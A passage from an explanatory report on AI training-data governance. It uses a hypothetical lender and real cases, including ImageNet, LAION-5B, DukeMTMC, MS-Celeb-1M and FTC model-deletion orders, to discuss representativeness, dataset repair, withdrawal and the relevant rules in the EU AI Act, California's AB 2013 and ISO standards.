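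Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group moved the gap by no more than three points in any of the eight comparisons. In the income data, changing a fifth of women's favourable labels did as much harm as leaving women out. Wrong labels did the most damage where other columns strongly indicated who belonged to the group. With 20% of the labels changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training produced a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons than including it did, though most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

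The loan results are the closest to the lender's case, but they are weak evidence. The dataset has only 1,000 loans, so each test set of 100 had about 19 younger applicants, and the gap varied by about 13 points between runs. The models used on tabular data were also simple, and may not have been able to learn a separate pattern for a small group however many records the group had.

Other evidence shows that having too little data on a group can matter. Alderman and colleagues cite a system for detecting acute kidney injury that worked less well for women because its training data contained too few of them. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) removed one sex at a time from the training images of a face detector. Without women's faces, the detector found fewer women, yet the gap in performance between the sexes narrowed. Removing men's faces widened it. Presumably the original detector was better at finding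 women, so removing them from the training data brought its performance on women down towards its performance on men. A narrower gap is not an improvement if the system does worse for one group and no better for the other.

More data from a group seems most likely to help when the group's inputs look different or relate differently to the outcome, as with faces, dialects or symptoms. It helps less when the model can learn the same pattern from everyone else, and it can do harm when the labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend keeping scarce, well-labelled records from disadvantaged groups for testing, where a shortage does the most damage. The lender could follow this advice by moving some of its young borrowers' records from the training set to the test set.

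### When nobody recorded the group

The lender knows its applicants' ages, but it may never have asked about ethnicity or disability. Laws differ on whether it can collect such details to look for bias. Even where the law allows it, people can have good reasons not to answer. Alderman and colleagues point out that in some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could expose them to imprisonment or execution.

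The best source of demographic data is usually a voluntary question to applicants, with the answers kept away from loan officers and the model. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, so the lender should compare the two groups on details it has for everyone, such as income and repayment. It should also report how many people chose "other" or "prefer not to say". A large "other" category can hide several groups with very different results.

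Some organisations infer the missing trait from a surname, postcode or photograph. Mistakes in this inference tend to hide unfairness. Suppose two groups are equally large and the method puts 20% of each in the wrong group. If the mistakes are unrelated to repayment, a real gap of 10 percentage points in refusal rates will look like a gap of 6, because each measured group includes members of the other. The method may also make more mistakes about some people than others, such as people from one ethnic group who live in mostly white areas. A gap found this way is a reason to investigate, but finding no gap is only weak evidence that the groups are treated fairly.

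If none of this is possible, the lender can compare districts using published census figures, or ask a small panel of volunteers for their details and study only them. Neither would reveal much about small groups, so the datasheet should say that nobody has checked whether the dataset represents them.

### Data gathered from the web

The procedure is hard to apply to the huge collections that developers use to train image generators and language models. These models have many uses, so there is no single population of use. A collection might match the world's population, the users of one product or the people who publish web pages, and these groups differ greatly.

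Researchers can count who appears in a dataset. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images. The software labelled about 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as mixed or unclear. It labelled race as unclear for more than half of the people. It labelled about 28% of the total as White, roughly four times the share labelled as Black, the next largest group.

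Software assigns these labels from people's appearance, so they don't establish how those people identify. When Girrbach and colleagues asked two people to label a sample by race and ethnicity, the two agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the software. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) used a sample of a million image links to study a larger collection. A random sample of that size is more than enough to estimate the main groups' shares, so the uncertainty comes from the labels, and more images wouldn't reduce it. The study also found a very similar mix of people in the English part of the collection and the part in other languages, so adding languages does not necessarily change that mix.

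Counting people also doesn't show how the dataset portrays them. Girrbach and colleagues found that people labelled as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as their overall share would predict, and Black people about one and a half times as often. This imbalance could occur even in a dataset that contained every group in the right proportion.

Such associations carry over into models. Girrbach and colleagues took many words, such as "sailor", and compared the share of images captioned with each word that showed women with the gender bias for that word in models trained on this collection or similar data. A straight-line relationship accounted for roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in bias between words. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions with these words accompanied images of people who weren't white.

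For a particular product, testing how well it works for each group is more useful than counting who is represented in the training data. If the lender bought a language model to answer customers' questions, it could not realistically check whose writing the model learned from, but it could collect real questions from young, old, rural and non-native-speaking customers and compare the quality of the answers.

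### The STANDING Together recommendations

Health researchers have developed the most detailed guidance for these checks. In December 2024, the international project STANDING Together published 29 recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues describe. Eighteen are for people who create health datasets, and 11 are for people who use them to build or test AI.

Dataset creators should describe which groups a dataset contains, which are missing and why, and how they recorded each person's traits. They should also report how many entries are "unknown" or "other", and name any labels at high risk of bias, such as cost used as a measure of need. Dataset users should identify in advance which groups the planned tool might put at risk, drawing on published research, specialists and people with relevant experience. They should then report the tool's performance for each group with a measure of uncertainty,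 look for problems in other groups, and plan how to manage any risks they find.

The recommendations include no compulsory list of groups, since a characteristic such as caste may affect health in one country but be irrelevant in another. They also set no minimum share or number of people for any group, and developers respond with a written explanation instead of a yes or no. This flexibility suits a field that covers everything from rare diseases to national screening. But it also lets a developer follow every recommendation with a dataset that represents patients badly, as long as they admit it and explain the consequences.

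More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients and regulators. Their agreement may be weaker than it appears, because participation in the online votes fell from 194 people in the first round to 71 in the third, and no round removed any items. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired participants may have accepted most items. A final meeting of 26 people removed three.

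A year later, Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, reported that the UK's Medical Research Council and medical regulators in the UK and Australia had acknowledged the recommendations. They added that adoption needed more work, supporting tools were lacking, and following the recommendations in full could be expensive for health services already short of money. Their example, a tool to detect when pregnant women's health is deteriorating, shows how a hospital system might apply the recommendations but does not measure whether doing so makes care fairer.

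## Repairing, restricting or withdrawing a flawed dataset

The lender now knows that its file has 720 wrong default labels, 8,000 wrong incomes, and too few young and rural borrowers. These faults need different repairs, and each repair has to reach the file and the copies and models built from it.

### Writing the plan

A remediation plan should begin by assessing the fault's severity, which determines how fast the lender must act and whether the model can stay in use meanwhile. Severity depends mostly on how much the fault can harm people and whether the harm is continuing. The income error is harmless in the branch planning table but serious in the credit model, which helps decide who gets a loan.

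The lineage graph then shows which tables and models contain the error. The lender's plan might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | A supplier entered monthly income as annual income in 8,000 city applications. |
| Severity | High. The credit model is in use and may approve loans that people can't afford. |
| Affected versions | Merged file, versions 1 to 3, and the training, test and collections tables. |
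| Affected models | Credit model and collections model. |
| Until the repair | A loan officer checks every application with an annual income below 10,000. |
| Repair | Correct the incomes from the paper forms, rebuild the tables and retrain both models. |
| Owner | Credit data manager. |
| Deadline | Two weeks for the data, six for the models. |
| Test of success | In a new random sample of 300 corrected records, at least 298 match the paper forms. No table in use contains an old income. The new credit model's estimates for low-income applicants match their actual defaults in the corrected test records. |
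| Notice | Tell the credit and collections teams which versions to stop using, and update the datasheet. |

The lender should decide how it will judge the repair before starting, because a team that has just finished one will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. The plan should also cover decisions the models have already made. Retraining does not help a borrower struggling with a loan the lender should have refused, or a reliable rural applicant it rejected because of a wrong label. The lender could offer the borrower easier terms and invite the rejected applicant to apply again.

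Public datasets need a similar process, but their makers usually don't know who has copies. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes one for benchmarks, the public test datasets that researchers use to compare models. Its three phases are assessment, a written report and notification of users. Outcomes range from an update that keeps the sound parts to complete withdrawal. If a benchmark's developers have abandoned it, a government agency or industry group can withdraw it and add it to a public list.

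*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) says that sites hosting datasets can issue a new version number whenever a data file changes and list a person who answers questions about the dataset. After a dataset is withdrawn, they can keep a permanent page with the reasons and the original description, so that anyone who finds an old copy can look it up.

The Stanford and Accenture survey can't show how many companies have such plans, because a single question covered both the plans and documentation.

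### Choosing a repair

| Option | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | The true value survives somewhere, such as on a paper form | A blanket rule can spoil entries that were right |
| Relabel | There is good evidence for the right label | New labellers may share the old prejudice |
| Collect more | A group has too few records, and its labels are sound | It takes time, and new records can repeat old faults |
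| Reweight | The groups are present but in the wrong proportions | The model relies more heavily on a few people |
| Delete records | Nobody can repair them, or the organisation had no right to them | The mix of people in the dataset changes |
| Restrict use | The fault matters for some tasks but not others | Copies may lose the warning |
| Withdraw | The fault makes any use harmful | Existing copies stay in circulation |
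| Retrain the model | The model has learned from the fault | Large models cost a lot to retrain |
| Unlearn | Retraining costs too much | The model may keep what it was supposed to lose |

A model trained on a flawed dataset keeps making the same mistakes after the data is repaired or restricted, because only retraining or unlearning changes the model itself.

The lender can relabel its rural records if the rural bank's repayment history shows how late each borrower was. If that history is lost, it should restrict those records to tasks that don't need a default label. It can give young borrowers' records more weight immediately, but collecting more of them will take a year or more because new loans have no outcome until then. For rural borrowers, the lender should relabel before reweighting, because otherwise it will give the wrong labels more influence.

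### Correcting the lender's incomes

Deleting the 8,000 records with wrong incomes would be the quickest repair, but the lender would lose 8,000 sound repayment outcomes because of a mistake in one column. Deletion could also make the age mix less representative. If 3,000 of the records belong to applicants under 30, perhaps because the branches that used paper forms were near a university, deleting them would leave 7,000 borrowers under 30 in a file of 92,000. Their share would fall from 10% to 7.6%, further below their 20% share of expected applicants, and the weight needed to correct the age mix would rise from 2.0 to 2.6.

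A less drastic option is to blank out only the wrong incomes and keep the rest of each record. This preserves the age mix, but the model might learn a pattern specific to the branches that used paper forms and apply it to anyone with no recorded income.

Correcting the incomes is better if the lender can verify the correction. Multiplying every income by 12 works only if the supplier made the same mistake throughout. If one of its typists entered annual figures correctly, a borrower who earns 36,000 a year would appear to earn 432,000 after the correction. The lender should therefore compare a random sample of the paper forms with the file before changing anything. If it checks 300 forms and all of them show the monthly mistake, it can be 95% confident that exceptions make up no more than about 1% of the batch, or 80 records. (When a sample contains no exceptions, this limit is roughly 3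 divided by the sample size.) It can look for any remaining exceptions by checking entries above, say, 10,000, since few of its borrowers earn that much in a month.

The lender then saves the corrected file as version 4, recalculates the debt-to-income ratio, and rebuilds the training, test and collections tables. It should keep version 3 but restrict access to it, because someone may later need to explain a decision made using the old model.

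### Removing data from a trained model

Retraining without the unwanted records is the surest way to remove their effect. The lender can retrain its credit model cheaply, but a developer that spent many millions on training a large language model will want a less expensive method. Machine unlearning methods try to turn a trained model into the one the developer would have got without the unwanted records.

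Exact methods require the developer to prepare in advance by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' predictions. Suppose the lender had split its 80,000 training records at random into ten parts. If one applicant withdrew consent, the lender would have to retrain only one of the ten models. But the 6,400 wrong incomes would be spread across all ten parts, about 640 in each, so to correct them the lender would have to retrain all ten models. Splitting can also make predictions worse, because each model learns from less data.

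Approximate methods adjust the weights of the finished model, for example by training a language model further so that it does badly on the unwanted material. This costs much less than retraining, but it is hard to tell whether it has worked. A model that no longer reproduces a passage when asked directly may still do so when the request is reworded or after a little more training. Stronger adjustments can damage what the model knows about related subjects. It may also be unclear what to remove, since thousands of documents can contain the same fact.

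Even perfect unlearning would be the wrong repair for the income error, because the lender would end up with the same model as if it had deleted the records, with the same loss of young borrowers. Unlearning is better suited to data that a developer had no right to use.

### Errors in test data

A repair should cover the test data too, because otherwise the lender can't tell whether the new model is better. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten of the most widely used test datasets. A program flagged examples whose labels differed from a model's predictions. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was checked. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

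On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of more than 50 million sketches. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000. The true rates are probably higher because the workers checked only the examples the program had flagged.

Correcting these errors did not change the models' ranking. But Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes better than smaller models had. On the mislabelled images, the larger models did better than the smaller ones when scored against the original labels, but worse when scored against the corrected labels. If the share of such images in ImageNet's test data had been 6% higher, the small model ResNet-18 would have outperformed the larger ResNet-50.

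If the lender compares models on its uncorrected test data, the model that most closely reproduces the rural bank's 30-day rule will score best. To avoid choosing that model, the lender could check every rural record labelled "default" in the test data. There are only about 240 of these records, and about 144 of them are labelled wrongly.

A program alone can't make these corrections. Only about half of the labels it flagged in the ten datasets were wrong, so deleting them all would have thrown out nearly as many good labels as bad ones. Most of the five workers agreed on a single replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet. In many of the others, the picture showed two things with equally good labels, or the workers couldn't agree. A program of this kind could also miss many of the lender's wrong labels, because a model trained on them would predict that rural borrowers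 will default.

Northcutt and colleagues published corrected versions of the test sets. Another group had already relabelled ImageNet's test images in 2020, allowing several labels per image and leaving 3,500 images without a label. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reports that researchers now use this version, ImageNet-ReaL, alongside the original. Publishing both scores lets readers compare new models with old ones, but someone who sees only one score needs to know which labels it is based on.

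### ImageNet's person categories

ImageNet's labels for people needed a larger repair. Its creators took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and used search engines to collect pictures for each one. By 2011, the full dataset had about 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Of these categories, 2,832 described people, and some of those were racial or sexual slurs.

The ImageNet team disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 while it reviewed the categories used to label people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that 12 graduate students marked every category that was offensive or could cause offense if misapplied, such as a label for a person's religion. The 1,593 categories they marked contained 600,040 images. Paid workers then rated how easily each category brought a picture to mind. A philanthropist, for example, is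 hard to picture. Only 158 categories passed both reviews.

The repaired version of ImageNet came out in March 2021. ImageNet (2021) reported removing 2,702 categories, but Luccioni and Crawford's category counts from before and after the repair differ by 2,674. They also found 25,593 images from deleted categories still in the dataset, because those images had a second label. For example, some pictures from the deleted category "lover" remained under "bosom". Anyone planning a repair therefore has to state whether they will delete only a label or also every picture that carried it.

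Luccioni and Crawford object to the approach as well as the result. The surviving categories include "stranger" and "friend", which depend on a relationship that no photograph can show, and nobody had asked the people pictured for consent. In their view, assigning an identity to someone from a photograph is wrong in itself, so better filtering could not repair the dataset. Yang and colleagues accepted part of this argument, warning that it is not necessarily ethical to infer even a "safe" label from a picture. Both sides would remove the slurs, but they disagree about whether any set of person categories is acceptable.

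Few developers seem to have adopted the repaired version. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models from a popular online library and recorded which version of the full dataset each one was trained on. The right-hand column counts only the models trained after the repair.

| Version of ImageNet | All models | Trained after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired version of 2021 | 1 | 1 |
| Withdrawn version of 2011 | 24 | 9 |
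| Google's version, with two extra categories | 32 | 4 |
| Microsoft's version, with the categories in a different order | 6 | 6 |
| Smaller version made by other researchers | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **65** | **20** |

The figure of one in 65 understates uptake of the repaired version, since 45 of the models came before the repair. One in 20 is a better measure, although those 20 models belong to five families and so may reflect the choices of only five teams. The official site no longer offered the 2011 version, but other sites did, and Google and Microsoft had their own copies. Developers may also have preferred the old version because it let them compare their results with earlier ones.

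### Datasets that their makers withdrew

The creators of Tiny Images withdrew the dataset instead of repairing it. Introduced in 2006, it contained 79.3 million small pictures from internet searches. Prabhu and Birhane audited it and other image collections in *Large image datasets* (2020), and drew attention to offensive labels and a lack of consent. According to VentureBeat, nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with a racial slur. The creators decided that the pictures were too numerous and too small for people to check by eye. In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, they said the withdrawal was permanent and asked everyone to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Researchers still use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular test datasets made up of pictures from Tiny Images.

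The withdrawals of two face and person recognition datasets in 2019 were much less clear. DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus, recorded by eight cameras in 2014 without their consent. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M had about 10 million images of "celebrities", many of whom were fairly ordinary people. Both disappeared from their official sites after an investigation by the researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research rules, but not through an official channel. The date of DukeMTMC's removal is also uncertain. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) puts it on 2 June 2019, while other researchers put it in April.

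Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured how often papers used DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after the two datasets were withdrawn. They listed papers that cited either dataset or something derived from it, then read a 20% sample to see which had used the data. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, which suggests totals of about 365 and 270 uses that year.

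Some of these papers were probably under way before the datasets were withdrawn, and not all of their authors would have known about the withdrawals. But Peng and colleagues call the figures lower bounds, because they exclude papers that the search missed and all use outside published research.

Copies account for most of the continued use. Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 72 were of derived datasets, and 63 of those were of DukeMTMC-ReID. Its makers had cropped images of people from the original video to test whether a program could recognise the same person on different cameras. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets containing its images were still available. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available through file-sharing sites, and five derived datasets containing its images were available from other sources. Twenty GitHub projects also offered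 models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

The withdrawals also removed some useful restrictions. MS-Celeb-1M's licence had allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution, but the licence disappeared with the official site. Only three of 21 projects that had released models trained on the dataset stated the same non-commercial limit. Peng and colleagues recommend that creators keep the licence and documentation online after a withdrawal, state plainly that nobody should use the data, and try to have the same notice posted wherever copies remain. They also want conferences to require researchers to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. They did not count later uses of Tiny Images, so they could not tell whether its clearer withdrawal statement worked better.

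*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) repeated part of the check in December 2022 and found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M. The search relied on the dataset's name appearing in web results, so it would have missed projects that used the data under another name. The low count therefore may not mean that use had fallen sharply.

Withdrawal also hinders researchers who study faulty datasets. If a dataset has shaped models that are still in use, outsiders may need to see it to understand those models' mistakes. The usual compromise would be to end public downloads but let approved investigators inspect a secured copy, though this wouldn't be appropriate for material that is illegal to possess.

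### LAION-5B and its reissue

LAION-5B contains links to more than 5.8 billion images, but not the images themselves. On 19 December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of these links led to images of child sexual abuse. He suspected more than 3,000 cases, and the investigation had confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the dataset, took it down the same day and told users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links.

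LAION took eight months to repair LAION-5B. Child protection organisations in the UK and Canada supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links (LAION, 2024). LAION had already computed hashes for the images in its dataset, so it could compare the two lists without anyone opening a suspect image. It removed 2,236 matching links and released the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024.

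LAION calls 2,236 links an upper limit, since many of them were probably dead by then. The limit covers only material the organisations already knew about, because a hash list can't identify an image that nobody has reported. LAION therefore also discarded about 65 million entries that a filter had rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious words. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out most other sexual content.

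LAION also gave people with old copies a way to clean them, by comparing their copy with the new list and deleting any entries that are not on it. A list of just the 2,236 links would have been a directory of abuse images, but in the comparison they are mixed with tens of millions of harmless entries that LAION removed at the same time. This is much more practical than asking people to delete everything, although it works only for those who hear about it and choose to act.

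The reissue did not change models already trained on the old version. Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that one of these, an old version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, remained easy to obtain until late August 2024, when the company Runway ML removed it. Anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

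LAION complained that it learned of the findings from journalists only a day before publication. It argued that researchers should tell a dataset's maker first, as people who find software security flaws usually do, so that the maker can act sooner. An organisation can make this easier by naming a contact in its datasheet and making sure somebody reads the messages.

### Orders to delete models

Developers seldom voluntarily delete a model, but a regulator can require it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained data. A company that deleted only the data could still benefit from it through the trained model.

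The first such order, in 2019, concerned Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had collected data from Facebook users. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it covered any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from that data. A January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, applied the same requirement to face recognition. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*, the FTC alleged that the app used face recognition by default and that the company kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had 90 days to delete the models, and in January 2022, under the new name Paravision, it reported that it had done so.

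In 2022 the FTC also acted against WW International over a health app for children as young as eight, alleging that the company had collected their data without parental consent (Akin Gump, *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms*, 2022). In 2023 an order required Ring, Amazon's camera company, to delete algorithms as well as data. CyberScoop counted five such cases in all up to that point, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

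The words "in whole or in part" make these orders severe. If the lender had obtained its supplier's 8,000 applications improperly, a similar order would cover both the credit and collections models, although those applications make up only 8% of the merged file. The lender would also have to find every such model, which it could not do without lineage records. These orders do not cover honest mistakes, so the lender's income error would not lead to one.

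In March 2026 the FTC settled a case against the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had broken its privacy promises by giving Clarifai, a face recognition developer, access to users' photos and locations. Clarifai had received about three million photos in 2014. On 7 April 2026 it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the settlement imposed no fine on OkCupid or Match.

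The deletion came about twelve years after the transfer, and the published evidence for it is Clarifai's own statement. Everalbum likewise confirmed its own compliance. An inspector checking such a statement would need the company's lineage records and access to its stored models, and would still struggle to rule out a hidden copy.

The FTC may now order the deletion of data and algorithms less often. On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called it one of "the more extreme measures", according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). The agency still ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data in June 2026, after a breach exposed the details of more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026). That case concerned weak security and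 data the company had kept too long, so it is weak evidence of what the FTC would do with a model trained on improperly obtained data.

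## What laws and standards require, and what developers have filed

The FTC's deletion orders come after a company has misused data, whereas newer laws require companies to record and check their data in advance. The most demanding of these, the EU's rules on data for high-risk AI systems, did not yet apply in December 2026. Two narrower laws did apply, one in the EU and one in California. They require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not that the data be representative.

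### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act binds the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, school admissions and credit scoring (Annex III), and those that are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). If the hypothetical lender operated in the EU, it would be the provider of its own credit model.

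| Topic in Article 10 | What it would mean for the lender |
|---|---|
| Origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection | Name the city branches, the rural bank and the supplier, and note that applicants gave their details to get a loan |
| Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Describe how the credit team merged the two files and corrected the incomes |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | Write down both definitions of default |
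| Biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination | Compare wrongful refusals between groups and reduce any unfair gap |
| Gaps that prevent compliance | Say that the file contains no refused applicants, and how to make up for that |
| Relevant, sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible | Correct the 720 labels and deal with the shortage of young and rural borrowers |

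The Act sets no figure for "sufficiently representative". The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and the provider must consider the place and setting of use. The lender would therefore have to justify its shortage of rural borrowers. A company that uses someone else's high-risk system has a lighter duty, which covers only the input data it controls.

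Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents and mentions datasheets by name. The datasheets should cover each dataset's provenance, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and how it labelled and cleaned them. National regulators can demand the documentation and the datasets, but the public has no right to see the documentation. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can get the documentation through the regulator.

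For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, providers assess their own compliance. No outsider has to read a lender's documentation before its model goes into service, but the lender faces legal penalties if its declaration of compliance is wrong.

A provider that finds its system in breach of the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a remediation plan, but the duty applies to the system, not the dataset. The lender would have to repair its credit model, but the Act would not require it to look for the collections team's copy of the file unless the collections model also counted as high-risk.

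### When these duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus did not change most of Article 10's requirements.

Systems already in service on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that put its credit model into service in November 2027 and then did not change it might never have to comply with Article 10. It is unclear whether retraining the model on corrected data would count as a significant change. If it did, the exemption would give the lender a reason not to repair its data. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

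### Sensitive data for bias checks

EU data protection law places special restrictions on the use of data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced that provision with Article 4a, which already applies. It extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI.

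Six conditions apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. The organisation must:

- have no other data that would do the job, including synthetic or anonymised data
- limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect them, for example by replacing names with codes
- control and document who has access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends
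- record why it needed them

Two of these conditions could make later checks harder. On a plain reading, a lender relying on Article 4a could not share data on applicants' ethnicity with an outside auditor. After deleting the data, it would also have to collect it again to test the next version of its model. The EU's data protection authorities had recommended strict limits of this kind in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

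Although the permission is wider, Article 4a explicitly does not require users of high-risk systems, or anyone involved with other systems, to look for bias.

### Public summaries of training content

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the Commission's AI Office. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Open-source models are not exempt. A company that refines another firm's model has to describe only the data it added, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

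Providers must use the template to report the types of source, the latest date of collection and the amount of each kind of content. They give the amounts in broad bands, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They must also name large public datasets, identify their web crawlers and list the domains from which they scraped the most content. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) describes the result as transparency in aggregate rather than in detail. The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly but does not investigate each copyrighted work.

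The AI Office could not penalise anyone during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright and contacted developers that had published no summary. A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

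### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California. It would not cover the lender's credit model, because the model produces a risk estimate rather than text or images.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must address twelve topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include the data's sources or owners, when the developer collected the data, how it cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on the state's general law against unfair business practices.

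xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general in December 2025. It relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). That was not a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July the Center for AI and Digital Policy expected a decision later in the year (CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026)).

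### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Its five controls on data require the organisation to document how it manages data for AI development, how it acquires and selects data, what data quality it requires, how it records provenance and how it prepares data. The organisation chooses its own quality requirements and may leave out a control if it gives a reason.

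The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality in more detail. It defines terms, provides measures of qualities such as completeness, balance and representativeness, and sets requirements for managing data quality. The lender could use these measures to quantify its shortage of rural borrowers, but the series sets no universal pass mark, so the lender would have to decide for itself whether the file was good enough.

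In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to document how they collected and selected data, including whether the data are representative. It also asks them to evaluate bias and plan how they will respond to the risks they find. NIST issues no certificate, so a company's statement that it follows the framework is a self-report.

The EU's own standards will carry more legal weight. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the European Parliament reported that the rest were still in development. These include the standards on datasets and bias, so providers have no official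 standard explaining what "sufficiently representative" means.

### What certification tests

Organisations can have an outside body certify that they meet ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor reads procedures, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation's management system meets the standard and works as described. The auditor does not normally test a model for bias or compare labels with the original evidence.

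The lender could therefore earn a certificate with 720 wrong labels in its file. Suppose its quality procedure requires a label on every record and a manager's approval for every merger of files. If the lender followed both rules, the auditor would find the paperwork in order. A procedure that also required one definition for each label would have exposed the fault, but the standard lets the lender decide whether to include that rule.

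An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only a stated scope, which may be a single department or product. It also doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

The table sets the four practices against each rule. None of the rules requires full traceability in both directions.

| Rule | Documentation | Traceability | Representativeness | Remediation | Status in December 2026 |
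|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 11 | Detailed, for regulators | Origin and preparation | Required, with no set threshold | Biases and gaps | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53 summary | Public summary | Main sources | Not covered | Only removal of illegal content | Applies; older models have until August 2027 |
| AB 2013 | Public summary | Sources or owners | Not covered | Description of any cleaning | Applies; xAI has challenged it |
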